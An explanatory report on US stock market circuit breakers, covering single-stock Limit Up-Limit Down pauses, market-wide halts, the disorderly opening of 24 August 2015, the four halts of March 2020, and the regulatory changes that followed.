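S&P Dow Jones Indices has dealt with part of the problem. The MWCB Working Group reports that after the disorderly openings of 24 August 2015, S&P began to calculate the S&P 500 from prices on all exchanges. If a stock is slow to open on its primary listing exchange, the index can now use a fresh price as soon as the stock trades elsewhere. The change doesn't help with paused stocks, since a Trading Pause stops trading in them on every exchange.

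The choice of index also helps limit stale prices. The Working Group found that S&P 500 stocks almost always open with a trade. It also considered the Russell 3000 and Wilshire 5000, which include thousands of smaller companies. Their stocks pause far more often, so a broader index could contain more stale prices, though most of those stocks would have little weight.

### Should pauses count towards a market-wide halt?

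Under SIFMA's proposal, if all the large stocks paused at 5% down in the fast fall, the number of pauses would trigger a market-wide halt even though the index couldn't trigger one. The halt would stop trading in futures as well as shares, and give every stock the same 15 minutes before reopening.

Simply counting paused stocks would work badly, however, because most pauses are in small companies' stocks and have little to do with the market as a whole. LULD also pauses stocks that rise too fast. A usable rule would have to count only stocks at their lower bands and weight them as the index does. Large stocks pause so rarely that such a rule would hardly ever trigger by chance. But bad news about one industry could pause several large stocks at once, so the threshold would have to be high enough to keep the rest of the market open in that case. Neither SIFMA's view, as the SEC summarised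 it, nor the SEC's own question included a number.

The MWCB Working Group returned in 2021 to the question, which the SEC had raised in 2012. It found no evidence in the four market-wide halts of March 2020, because no more than three S&P 500 stocks had been paused before any of them. It left open whether many pauses might precede a future market-wide halt. It also allowed that a day with many pauses and no market-wide halt might lead people to ask whether there should have been one.

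March 2020 was a poor test because none of the four falls resembled a sudden drop in the middle of a calm day, which is when the bands could hold the index above Level 1. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight. When a stock opens 7% lower, the opening price normally becomes its reference price, so the stock starts the day in the middle of its bands. The index therefore falls 7% as the stocks open, and few of them pause. The fourth fall took around two hours.

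The Working Group recommended making the market-wide rules permanent without changes, and the New York Stock Exchange adopted the group's conclusions in its July 2021 SEC filing. The SEC's approval in 2022 made permanent a design that still had no pause-based trigger. The lack of evidence was a fair reason not to rush into adding a new trigger, but a weaker reason to be confident in the existing one, because the event that would test it had not occurred.

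Another remedy for stale prices would be to trigger market-wide halts using the price of an S&P 500 fund or future instead of the index. That price reflects what traders think all 500 companies are worth, including any whose shares are paused. The Working Group considered this and decided against it. A single product's price can move even when the value of the underlying shares has not changed. On 21 December 2020, for example, a burst of orders lifted the largest S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378.46 before it fell back to $367.50, all within one second. A similar move downwards could halt the whole market by mistake, particularly on a day when prices had already fallen.

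The Working Group also pointed out that a fund can itself be subject to price bands. This is a serious weakness in a sudden general fall, the case that matters most here. The largest S&P 500 fund is in Tier 1, so it would reach its own lower band at 5% down, along with the stocks it holds. The E-mini is outside LULD, but CME has its own mechanisms for pausing it. A futures price might still be useful as a second measure when many stocks have stopped trading, without being the trigger on an ordinary day.

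### Which switch trips first?

Selectivity requires the safeguard nearest the fault to act first. The US rules easily meet this standard when the trouble is in a single company. If a stock makes up 2% of the S&P 500 and loses half its value, the index falls by 1%. LULD pauses the stock, perhaps several times, and the rest of the market stays open.

The bands also help prevent senseless trades from triggering the market-wide breaker. If a stock that makes up 1% of the index trades at one cent, as some stocks did on 6 May 2010, the index falls by almost one percentage point. A few such trades could therefore have brought the index much closer to a market-wide halt. With a 5% band, the same stock can lower the index by only about 0.05 percentage points before it has to pause. This is the best argument for having the bands act first in a fast fall, and CME left it out of its objection. Until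 buyers have had time to respond, nobody can tell whether a 5% drop in a few seconds reflects a real change in value or an empty order book.

The rules are less selective when a few large companies dominate the index. If ten companies made up 35% of the S&P 500 and each lost 20% in a day, the index would be down 7% even if no other stock had moved. Level 1 would then halt the whole market because ten stocks had fallen, since the market-wide breaker measures only the weighted index and doesn't test how widely a fall has spread.

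In the US stock market, the 15-second wait applies only to the single-stock pause. If a fall takes the index to Level 1 just as the stocks reach their bands, the market-wide halt begins about 14 seconds before any of them could pause. Electrical engineers often do the reverse, making the main switch slower than the fuses so that a fuse has time to clear the fault.

The exchanges chose the 15-second period because they considered it long enough to attract buyers and short enough to limit uncertainty, reasons unrelated to the market-wide breaker. According to the LULD order in the Federal Register, the fund company Vanguard and the Investment Company Institute, a trade body for funds, asked for a longer period, such as 30 seconds, so that investors could take in the news and respond. SIFMA, the Managed Funds Association and the broker Scottrade thought 5 seconds would be enough for modern trading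 systems.

The order in which the two levels trigger matters less in the market than it does for the fuses and main switch in a house. A blown fuse removes the fault from the circuit, so the main switch has no further reason to trip. A Trading Pause doesn't remove a general shortage of buyers, and waiting for 500 separate pauses would only postpone the market-wide halt. Pauses also make the index a less accurate measure of the trouble. A paused stock stops pulling the index down because the index still uses its old price, whether or not the trouble is over. In a house, the current through the main switch drops after a fuse blows because the fault is gone.

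Both levels are also weaker late in the day, when only Level 3 can halt the market and large stocks have double-width bands. If the market falls 15% from 3:40, for example, only the single-stock level can respond. The exchanges wanted to protect the normal close in both cases. According to the Federal Register, CME, Chilton and the Managed Funds Association told the SEC that allowing only Level 3 halts late in the day left the market exposed, and proposed that a 13% fall after 3:25 should end trading for the day. Six of the firms and associations that commented on LULD wanted no price bands in the last ten minutes, because they feared that pauses would give stocks different closing times and leave traders unable to finish hedging. The exchanges kept the bands but widened them.

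The two levels are most closely connected when trading resumes after a market-wide halt, because exchanges other than a stock's primary listing exchange wait for new LULD bands before reopening it. The 2012 changes let these exchanges reopen a stock after 15 minutes even if the primary exchange had not, but the MWCB Working Group notes that many of them, if not all, have since adopted the waiting rule themselves. Waiting prevents a stock from trading without a price band at one of the most uncertain moments of the day.

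## What happens when hundreds of single-stock halts fire and the market-wide one does not?

On Monday 24 August 2015, US exchanges declared 1,278 Trading Pauses, compared with about 39 on a typical day. Shares in Asia had dropped overnight on fears about the Chinese economy, and US prices followed at the opening. At the lowest point, the companies in the S&P 500 had lost about 8% of their value. The market-wide breaker didn't trigger, even though its Level 1 threshold was 7%.

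### The first fifteen minutes

The E-mini fell 5% before the stock market opened, the most CME allowed, and CME paused it from 9:25 to 9:30. According to an SEC staff research note summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, SPY, the largest S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% down and reached its low, 7.8% down, by 9:35. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price.

Large companies were more likely than smaller ones to fall sharply. Of the 41 largest, 21 (51%) dropped by 10% or more, including five of the top ten, compared with 30% of the 4,000 or so smaller companies.

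Much of the selling came through market orders, which set no price limit. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) compared the first half hour with an average day in July in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) report. Market orders accounted for 6.5 times as many shares on the NYSE and 7.7 times as many on NYSE Arca, its sister exchange, which lists most US ETPs. Many of these orders had probably begun as stop-loss orders. Meanwhile, buyers had pulled back. According to the SEC staff, the number of shares bid for or offered near the best price was down by more than 70% for the largest companies and more than 90% for ETPs.

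Nasdaq and NYSE Arca opened their stocks electronically at 9:30, but the NYSE relies partly on people. Each NYSE stock has a designated market maker, a firm that can delay the opening while it looks for buyers to balance the sellers. On an average day in 2015, 98% of NYSE-listed securities were open by 9:35. On 24 August, only 54% were open by 9:40 and 71% by 9:45. The delays had a sensible purpose, and the designated market makers put in about six times their usual amount of money at the opening. But the other exchanges didn't wait, so a stock could be falling on several exchanges while the NYSE still had no price for it.

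### Friday's prices in Monday's index

S&P Dow Jones Indices used to calculate the S&P 500 only from trades on each stock's primary listing exchange, so on 24 August the index used each NYSE stock's closing price from the previous Friday until the NYSE opened that stock. SEC staff compared the published index with three other measures of the same companies.

| Measure | Largest fall from Friday's close |
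|---|---|
| Published S&P 500 | 5.2% |
| E-mini future | 7% |
| Price of SPY | 7.8% |
| Value of SPY's holdings, from the latest trades on any exchange | 8% |

The published S&P 500 index stayed well above the other measures until about 9:42. SPY holds the index's stocks, so the value of its holdings is the best guide to what the index should have shown. By that measure, the index fell below the Level 1 trigger and the whole market should have halted for 15 minutes.

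The stale-price formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the distortion. At 9:35 the NYSE had opened 53% of its S&P 500 companies by market value. If NYSE-listed companies made up three-quarters of the index, which is an assumption, about 35% of the index was still at Friday's prices. The other 65% would have had to fall 10.8% to trigger Level 1. An 8% fall in every stock would have appeared as a 5.2% fall in the index, which matches the published low. The match is partly luck, because the various lows needn't have come in the same minute and the late openers may have fallen further than the rest. Even with just over an eighth of the index unopened, a true fall of 8% would not have triggered Level 1.

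In 2011 the SEC asked whether single-stock pauses could make the index stale. The index did become stale in 2015, but mainly because stocks opened late. The price bands barely restrained the largest stocks, because the bands were set from each stock's opening price and were still double width in the first 15 minutes. A large stock that opened 8% down could fall another 10% before it reached its band. Six of the 41 largest companies dropped more than 20% below Friday's close soon after opening, and only one of the six paused.

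A market-wide halt may not have improved matters. A halt starting at 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50, and by then SPY had recovered much of its loss without one. The halt would have interrupted the rebound in large companies. The case for a halt is much stronger for ETPs, which fared far worse that morning.

### Most pauses stopped prices that were rising

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says the SEC staff counted 1,058 pauses in 327 ETPs and 220 pauses in other securities. The NYSE divided the same total into 1,061 and 217. On the SEC staff's figures, at most 547 different securities paused, since the 220 other pauses involved at most 220 securities. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) confuses pauses with securities when it says over 1,200 stocks and funds were halted.

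About 80% of ETPs didn't pause at all, and many of the others paused repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues found that 79 securities paused at least five times each, for a total of 552 pauses. One fund paused 11 times.

More than 60% of the day's pauses came at the upper band. Of these, 88% came after 9:45, by which time SPY had been recovering for ten minutes. More than half of the day's pauses therefore interrupted a price recovery.

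The width of the bands explains much of this. At 9:45 the SIP halved them, so a fund that had fallen through wide bands had to recover through narrow ones. Suppose a Tier 1 fund falls from $50 to $40.50 in the first 15 minutes, in two steps of 10%. If it can then rise only 5% between pauses, it needs five steps to get back to $50, and each pause lasts at least five minutes. A market maker described this to the NYSE as "elevator down" and "stairs up". Fifty pauses began at 9:45, when the bands narrowed.

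The reopening auctions often failed to produce a stable price. NYSE Arca's collars limited how far auction prices could move, even when sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. Market makers complained that the exchange ended pauses before the orders balanced, so that funds soon hit another band. Exchanges also followed different rules after a pause, and ICI, the trade body for funds, thought this lack of coordination might have added to the volatility. *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, a news report in Financial Advisor, gives market orders as another cause.

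After some auctions, exchanges resumed trading a few thousandths of a second before the SIP sent the new price bands, so no bands were in force. As a result, 4,059 trades in 453 securities took place outside the new bands. In some cases the price dropped sharply in that interval and the security immediately paused again.

### Why market makers stopped buying the funds

An ETF should be worth about as much as the shares it holds, and market makers normally keep the two in line. If the fund trades for less than those shares are worth, they buy it and hedge against a further fall by selling the shares or an index future. Wilson and colleagues describe how this routine broke down, drawing on interviews that the consulting firm McKinsey conducted for the NYSE.

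Market makers first had to work out what a fund was worth, which was difficult when some of its holdings hadn't opened and others were paused. The NYSE publishes the balance of buy and sell orders before a stock opens, which gives some idea of the opening price. At that time, however, it stopped publishing this at 9:35, even for stocks that still hadn't opened.

A market maker who could value the fund still had to hedge it. Futures on the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100 were at their limits as the stock market opened, so they were difficult to sell. Selling the underlying shares was hard too, because an SEC rule generally prohibits short sales (sales of borrowed shares) at or below the best bid when a stock drops 10% in a day. That restriction took effect for more than 2,000 securities on 24 August, including the shares of companies that made up over 37% of the S&P 500's market value.

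A profitable trade could still become a loss if the exchange later cancelled one side of it. Suppose a market maker bought 100 shares of a fund at $96.00 and sold them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the exchange then cancelled the purchase as an obvious error but let the sale stand, the firm would have to buy the shares again and, with the fund back at $103, would lose $690. The exchanges cancelled very few trades, but nobody could have known that at 9:35.

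Some trading programs shut down automatically. They were built to profit from differences of a few hundredths of a percent between a fund's price and the value of its holdings, and they probably treated much larger differences as faulty data. Other firms reached their own risk limits and needed someone to override them. Some firms also worried that a market-wide halt would soon leave them holding shares they couldn't sell. The prospect of that halt may therefore have discouraged buying that morning, even though it never triggered.

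When a fund hit its band and paused, traders lost its price and a possible hedge, which made related funds harder to value. The SEC staff's figures on futures limits and short-sale restrictions partly support market makers' claim that the rules caused them to withdraw, though market makers have an obvious reason to blame the rules.

Late NYSE openings can't explain all of the mispricing, however. QQQ, the Nasdaq-100 fund, holds only Nasdaq-listed stocks, all of which opened at 9:30, yet it traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. Funds that hold foreign shares or bonds also usually trade without trouble while the markets for their holdings are closed. The NYSE concluded that its slow openings were at most a secondary cause. It had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the QQQ example supports it.

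### Which funds paused?

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) asked why some ETFs paused and others didn't. Of the 1,569 ETFs listed in the US, 302 paused at least once. The economists excluded funds that traded too rarely to give complete data and a category made up mainly of leveraged funds, which have unusual bands. This left 926 ETFs, of which 231 paused. For 180 of the 231, the first pause came before 9:45.

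They then ranked the funds by various properties and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter.

| Property of the fund | Chance of a pause, top quarter against bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days | 21 times as high |
| Trading volume in the first hour, relative to the four previous Mondays | 7 times as high |
| Loss of orders from the book in the first minute, relative to the same Mondays | 5 times as high |
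| Usual share of the fund that changes hands each day | One-third as high |

A fund's size, usual dollar trading volume, past volatility and usual number of waiting orders had no consistent relationship with pauses. Usually having plenty of buyers didn't help a fund if they left that morning.

The volume result is the least informative because it covers the whole first hour, and most of the first pauses came in the first 15 minutes. Some of the extra trading may have been a response to the price swings that caused the pauses. The economists measured correlation with the S&P 500 over the weeks before, so it doesn't have that problem. It also remained a predictor after they allowed for volume and lost orders, and other US share indexes gave the same result. They suggest this is because investors who want to quickly reduce their exposure to US shares sell broad funds first. Automated traders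 are also more active in those funds.

The economists' model used four properties to perfectly separate 20 very similar US share funds into those that paused and those that didn't. This is limited evidence for the model, because four properties give it a lot of freedom to fit 20 cases. Correctly predicting the pauses on another day would be stronger evidence.

The study suggests that pauses in funds did contain information about the market as a whole, since the funds most closely tied to it were the most likely to pause. But three funds that track the same index traded very differently that morning, according to a report by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research that forms part of the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). SPY and Vanguard's S&P 500 fund stayed fairly close to the E-mini, and the gap between their best bids and offers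 was about six times its usual width. The iShares S&P 500 fund paused twice, and between the pauses its gap was more than 250 times the usual width. All three funds held essentially the same shares, so the iShares pauses reflected a shortage of orders for that fund rather than the value of the index.

Cornerstone also found pauses in 90 of the 462 ETFs with listed options that it examined. (The SEC staff's cover memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number without a pause.) Only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds paused, compared with 23% of the least traded. This is slightly at odds with Gerig and Murphy's finding that usual trading volume didn't matter, though they measured volume in dollars and used a different sample.

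Options exchanges had to stop trading a fund's options whenever the fund paused. While they were open, options on the iShares fund had roughly the same bid-ask spreads as options on the other two funds, so the pause also closed an options market that was working about as well as the other two.

### The repairs

The first repair dealt with a fault that exchanges had noticed before August. If a stock or fund had no opening trade, the SIP set its first reference price at the midpoint between the best bid and offer on its primary listing exchange. Early in the morning these could be very far apart. Suppose a Tier 2 fund closed at $20 and the first quotes were a bid of $10 and an offer of $50. The midpoint was $30, and with the 20% bands then in force at the opening, the lower band was $24. An offer at the fund's true value of $20 was below that band, so the fund could pause even though its value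 had not changed.

Amendment 10 to the LULD plan, which the SEC approved in April 2016, replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. In the example, the bands become $16 and $24, with the true value in the middle. The exchanges' analysis, as Wilson and colleagues report it, suggested that the change could prevent 80–90% of such spurious pauses. That figure is a forecast and doesn't cover pauses with other causes. The new rule works less well on a morning like 24 August, because if a fund has really lost 8% overnight but has no opening trade, its bands are still centred on the previous day's higher close.

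According to ThinkAdvisor's *How Exchange Rules Can Ease Turbulent Markets* (2017), the exchanges also standardised their automated reopenings, eliminated the periods without price bands, and aligned the rules for cancelling erroneous trades with LULD. The market makers got the extendable pauses they had asked for. The double-width bands at the opening, which had helped cause the series of pauses, stayed until February 2020.

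The NYSE now also publishes order imbalances until each stock opens, however late, and it stopped accepting stop-loss orders in February 2016. Ending stop-loss orders probably did little to reduce the selling, because brokers can still hold these orders themselves and send the exchange a market order when the price is reached.

Regulators and researchers also considered tying a fund's halts to those of its holdings. Luis Aguilar, an SEC commissioner, asked whether an ETF should halt when many of its holdings are halted, as Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015) reports. The NYSE opposed the idea because funds are often the best source of a price when their holdings aren't trading. Cornerstone raised the possibility of exempting a fund from LULD when most of its holdings are trading normally. This could have kept the iShares fund open, but it would also have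 let its price fall further below the value of its holdings.

The effect of these repairs is hard to measure. The LULD Operating Committee found that ETPs rarely paused in 2025, but most days that year were ordinary, so we can't infer how the same funds would behave in another general sell-off at the opening.

The change to how the S&P 500 is calculated has a clearer effect. Themis Trading, a brokerage, had complained in 2011 that the main US indexes relied on prices from primary listing exchanges, which then handled only about one trade in four. Themis Trading's *Phantom Indexes Finally Addressed* (2015) quotes an October 2015 consultation in which S&P Dow Jones Indices asked investors whether it should use trades from all exchanges. S&P later made the switch, though closing prices still come from the primary exchange. Based on the SEC staff's figures, the new method would have shown the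 index down about 8% on 24 August and triggered a Level 1 halt.

The new method relies more on early trades away from the primary exchange, where there may be few orders, so a handful of badly priced trades in large companies could trigger a market-wide halt sooner. That risk seems acceptable in exchange for an index that doesn't include Friday's prices on a Monday morning.

### Would counting pauses have worked?

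In 2011, SIFMA proposed that enough single-stock halts should trigger a market-wide one, and the NYSE's 2016 report revived the idea. Wilson and colleagues suggested that the rule could count either the securities halted at one moment or all securities halted since the opening, perhaps only among S&P 500 members. They proposed using data from past volatile days to set the threshold.

A count of pauses across all securities would certainly have been high on 24 August, but a market-wide halt based on it might have come too late. More than 670 of the pauses were at upper bands after 9:45, so no more than about 600 can have come before then. A threshold above 600 would have halted the market during the recovery, partly because of pauses caused by rising prices. A lower threshold could have triggered a halt sooner, but most of the pauses counted would have been in ETPs, where one thinly traded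 fund could be counted several times.

Counting only S&P 500 members would probably have failed for the opposite reason, because the bands rarely paused the largest companies that morning, even after very large falls, and a stock that hasn't opened doesn't count as paused. The better warning sign, which a rule based on pauses would have missed, was the share of the index that wasn't trading on its primary exchange, about 35% at 9:35 under the assumption used earlier.

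Pauses are also a noisy signal on ordinary days. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) found that prices tended to return to their earlier bands after a pause, which suggests that many pauses come from a brief lack of orders and not from a lasting change in value. They also found a cluster of pauses and Limit States between 9:45 and 9:50, just after the bands narrowed, so a rule that counted pauses would partly have reflected LULD's own timetable.

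Technical faults can also pause many stocks at once, as two later incidents showed. On 24 January 2023, after an error involving a backup system, the NYSE's main system started the day as if it had already held the opening auctions in many stocks, so orders that should have been matched at a single price went into ordinary trading. Shares of several large companies jumped or plunged within moments. Dozens of stocks paused, but the S&P 500 barely moved that day. The NYSE later cancelled many of the trades.

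On 3 June 2024, the SIP for NYSE-listed stocks sent out incorrect price bands, and trading paused in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which were worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to have traded at $185.10, and the NYSE cancelled the erroneous trades. There was no general sell-off this time either.

In 2023 the pauses at least gave traders time to find the correct prices, while in 2024 the bands that should have blocked bad trades were wrong. Neither cluster of pauses justified halting the whole market. A market-wide halt triggered by pauses would therefore need a second condition, such as a large fall in S&P 500 futures, to distinguish a crash from a software fault. The futures fell that sharply in August 2015 but not in the two later incidents.

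The index data that the market-wide breaker relies on can also fail. Four days before the 2024 band error, live S&P 500 values stopped at 10:41 a.m. for more than an hour, as Bloomberg Law's *Index Pricing Glitch Causes Minor Disruptions for US Equities* (2024) reports. Individual stocks traded normally. If the SIP lost all its copies of the index feed during a crash, it couldn't check whether the index had hit any of the three market-wide triggers, and only the single-stock bands would still work.

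## What happened when the market-wide breaker fired in March 2020?

The S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on four days in March 2020, and each time the market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) halted US trading for 15 minutes. These were the first market-wide halts since October 1997. The fullest account comes from the MWCB Working Group, which the exchanges set up that autumn at the SEC's request. The group found only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021 on which the index had dropped that far, including the four in March 2020, which came within a span of eight trading days.

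### Four halts in eight trading days

| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500 stocks paused beforehand | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 3 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 0 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 0 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The first three falls began while the stock market was closed. Over the weekend before 9 March, COVID-19 deaths in Italy rose and Saudi Arabia announced plans to pump more oil, which sent the price of crude down by as much as 30%. Health authorities declared a pandemic shortly before the second halt. On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero, but shares still opened far lower the next morning. The fourth fall developed during trading hours on 18 March, when prices rose at first, then began to slide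 around 10:45 a.m. and reached Level 1 more than two hours later.

None of the four halts looks like a false alarm. The index fell further after each one, and on three of the days it closed more than 7% down. In 1997, by contrast, the breaker interrupted a 4.5% fall that most trading firms were handling without difficulty.

The halt on 16 March was the strangest because it began one second after the opening, before the great majority of S&P 500 companies had completed an opening auction on their primary listing exchange. Any stock that hadn't traded anywhere still counted in the index at Friday's closing price. If the stocks that had traded were down 12% on average, about as far as the whole index fell that day, they would have had to make up 58% of the index to produce a 7% fall. Most of their prices presumably came from exchanges other than their primary ones. S&P Dow Jones Indices had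 started counting trades on those other exchanges after August 2015, and under its old method the halt would almost certainly have come later. A few bad early prices don't seem to have triggered the halt too soon, since prices were even lower when trading resumed.

Another weakness is that Level 2 stops applying at 3:25 p.m. each day, and the market came close to testing this on 16 March. The index had recovered some of its loss when, at about 3:25 p.m., President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. Prices dropped again, and the index closed about one percentage point short of the 13% fall that triggers Level 2. A fall past 13% during that last decline would not have halted trading.

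### The upper level acted first

The single-stock bands played almost no part in the run-up to these halts. On 16 March, the market traded for only one second before the halt, so no stock could pause, because a pause requires 15 seconds in a Limit State. On 18 March, the market fell so slowly that few large companies' stocks reached their bands.

The Working Group counted 101 pauses on 9 and 12 March, nearly all in smaller stocks and funds. Only three were in S&P 500 stocks, so the count evidently excludes pauses after each market-wide halt began. Thirty-one came within 30 seconds of the opening. These early pauses help test a 2016 change that made the previous day's close the first reference price for any stock or fund without an opening trade. That price was badly out of date on both mornings, but 15 of the 31 pauses were in securities that had opened with a trade and had bands based on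 that morning's prices. At most 16 of the early pauses can therefore have come from an outdated close, so on this evidence the weakness in the rule is real but small.

The sequence was roughly the reverse of 24 August 2015, when hundreds of securities paused and no market-wide halt followed. March 2020 was closer to what a designer would want, because nearly every large stock was falling for the same reason and stopping them one at a time would have done little but add delay. The episode is weaker evidence about selectivity than it might have been, because on three of the four days prices had moved before the bands came into force.

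### Reopening the market stock by stock

A market-wide halt stops all stocks at once, but each stock reopens separately. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The SEC adds that every other security had reopened within 30 minutes, so the slowest could have been shut for about 45 minutes. Stocks reopened fastest on 18 March. They had already been trading for hours that day, which made them easier to price, and traders had gained practice from three halts in the previous nine days.

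The first halt caused some confusion about procedure. Trading firms in the Working Group recalled being unsure how exchanges differed in the way orders could be sent and canceled and in the price limits for auctions. During a halt, for example, Cboe's BZX exchange rejected new orders in the securities it lists until five minutes before the scheduled end. According to the CTA Plan overview, Nasdaq published the balance of buy and sell orders for its own listings throughout the 15 minutes.

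Much US share trading happens off exchanges, between brokers and their customers. FINRA, which oversees brokers, normally keeps this trading halted until the primary listing exchange has reopened the stock. In September 2020, its rules allowed an exception if the primary exchange had still not reopened the stock after a further 15 minutes and the stock was already trading on another exchange. But the other exchanges' rules made them wait for the primary exchange too, so it is hard to see when the exception would have applied.

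After trading resumed, many individual stocks paused. More paused at their upper bands than at their lower ones on three of the four days, and the numbers were about equal on 18 March. Pauses were most frequent on 16 March, especially in the first half hour after the reopening. The S&P 500 stocks that paused were more often those that hadn't held an opening auction before the halt, probably because their first auction price of the day was set without any earlier trading as a guide.

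Upward pauses also dominated in August 2015, partly because the bands narrowed as prices recovered. The exchanges had ended the wide opening bands by March 2020, so that explanation doesn't apply. More likely, many auctions cleared at prices too low. A large company's stock that rebounds 5% from its reopening price reaches its upper band even if it is still well below the previous day's close. Some funds also bet against the market and rise when it falls, so not every upward pause marks a recovery.

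A comparison between exchanges supports the idea that poor auction prices caused pauses. NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX used extendable collars in their reopening auctions after a market-wide halt, and Nasdaq did not. Across the four days, ETPs without an extendable collar were more likely to pause than those with one, in both the first five minutes and the first 30. The Working Group didn't adjust for differences between the funds that each exchange lists, so those differences may explain part of the gap. Nasdaq has since adopted extendable collars.

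The Working Group took the pauses as a sign that LULD worked as intended. Moise (2023), who used the COVID-19 crisis as a stress test of the single-stock rules, finds instead that they interfered with trading and fragmented the market at times of stress. She also links LULD events in some S&P 500 stocks to jumps in the price of SPY, a fund that tracks the index. The small number of pauses before each halt is therefore a poor measure of how much the single-stock rules affected trading that month.

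Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* describes a large increase in both LULD pauses and short-sale restrictions. The restriction applies to a stock that has dropped 10% and lasts for the rest of that day and all of the next. A stock that fell that far on Monday 16 March was still restricted on Tuesday, when the S&P 500 gained 6%. Market makers had complained in 2015 that the same rule made it harder to hedge the funds they were buying.

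### Futures that stopped too early and too late

In March 2020 the E-mini stopped falling too early before the opening and stopped trading slightly too late once the shares had halted.

CME didn't allow the E-mini, the most heavily traded product in the market, to trade more than 5% below its reference price overnight, and the contract reached that limit before each of the three morning halts. Suppose the S&P 500 had closed at 3,000. Ignoring the small gap between the future and the index, the E-mini could fall no lower than 2,850, while Level 1 was at 2,790. Once the E-mini was stuck at 2,850, traders couldn't tell from its price whether the index would open at 2,840, and trading would continue, or at 2,700, which would trigger an immediate halt.

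Traders could get price information from SPY that the E-mini couldn't provide, because SPY trades before the stock market opens and has no LULD bands until 9:30 a.m. On an average day in January 2020, barely a million SPY shares traded before the opening, within a price range of 0.66%. On the days of the halts, pre-opening volume was five to nine times as high, and the price range was 8.6% on 9 March, 7.9% on 12 March and 10% on 16 March.

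The Working Group reports that the NYSE opened its conference call each time before the index had fallen 7% and kept it open until every stock was trading again. The exchanges, regulators and clearing organisations were all on the distribution list. CME still halted trading about a minute late because its procedure was manual, and some 4,400 futures and options contracts traded during the delays, an average of 1,100 per halt.

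Exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late options trades, roughly 4,800 of them on Nasdaq's options markets and 180 on the NYSE's. CME let its late trades stand. A firm that bought SPY options just after a halt and sold E-minis to hedge them could therefore have had the options trade cancelled and been left with the futures. There is no report that this happened, and the numbers of late trades were small for markets of this size. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, says that coordination between exchanges worked "exceptionally well" during regular hours. Nasdaq later removed the delays in its options systems.

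On 12 October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7%, to match Level 1, and added a second limit of 3.5% that moves with the market. It also began reopening its index futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares reopen. A task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms had asked for the wider limit and the earlier reopening. Lowering Level 1 to 5% would also have aligned the two markets, but the Working Group rejected this because of the industry's experience in 1997 with triggers that were too low.

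The wider limit helps most when shares are heading for a fall of 5% to 7%. If the E-mini is down 6% and still trading, traders can expect stocks to open without an immediate halt. If it is down at its 7% limit, they can expect a halt but still can't tell how far stocks will fall at the open. On 16 March the index fell more than 12%, so even under the new rule, traders would still have needed SPY to judge how close the market was to Level 2.

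Reopening futures early may help less than it seems, because nobody can trade the underlying shares for those five minutes. Arbitrageurs who would normally buy cheap futures and sell shares against them may wait, so fewer traders than usual could be setting the E-mini price. The SEC made the rules permanent before any market-wide halt had tested the new arrangement.

### Did the halts calm the market?

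The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Its evidence that trading resumed in an orderly way is much stronger than its evidence that the halts calmed the market.

Its main measure of calm was how far the midpoint between a stock's best bid and offer moved from one second to the next. This movement was larger on the four days than in January or on the other days between 24 February and 1 May. After the reopenings, it settled at about the level of those other volatile days. For ETPs, it fell almost to January's level, apart from brief jumps around midday on 12 and 18 March.

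The SEC reviewed this analysis in 2022 and called the effect on volatility "inconclusive". Economists had shown in the 1980s that US share prices move most just after the opening and then settle down, so volatility would probably have fallen after 9:50 a.m. even without a halt. Three of the halts also came so early that there was little or no prior trading to compare with. The Working Group's measure of conditions before the 16 March halt covers a single second. The SEC also noticed that volatility seemed to rise after some reopenings, particularly in smaller companies' stocks, though the study can't show that the halts caused this either.

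The Working Group judged whether the halts had done harm mostly by the size of the auctions. The combined volumes of the opening and reopening auctions on the three mornings were close to the volume of an average opening in January, and the group inferred that the halts hadn't driven orders away. But January is a lenient comparison because trading was far heavier by March, so an auction of ordinary size may have been small for the number of people who wanted to trade. The SEC still accepted the finding and said the halts had no apparent harmful effect on the auctions or the supply of orders.

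Only the halt on 18 March allows a proper look at the market just before trading stopped. Between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m., the number of shares waiting at the best bid and offer was close to January's level for most types of stock. The Working Group presented this as a sign that the market had been in reasonable condition, but it also raises the question of whether the market needed a halt. SEC staff had argued after 1997 that market-wide halts should be kept for falls steep enough to threaten the supply of buyers, and on this measure buyers hadn't disappeared. The measure covers only the best prices and would miss thinning further down the order book, so it isn't conclusive. In smaller stocks and funds, the number of shares at the best prices dropped at around 1:30, about 20 minutes after trading resumed, and was back to normal by 2:00.

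The reopenings also depended on very few firms. The five firms that had been most active in January accounted for a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening auctions in almost every category of stock. The Working Group took this as evidence of the firms' importance, though the SEC pointed out that some of the orders may have belonged to their customers. Even so, the reopenings would probably have been rougher if one or two of those firms had stopped trading.

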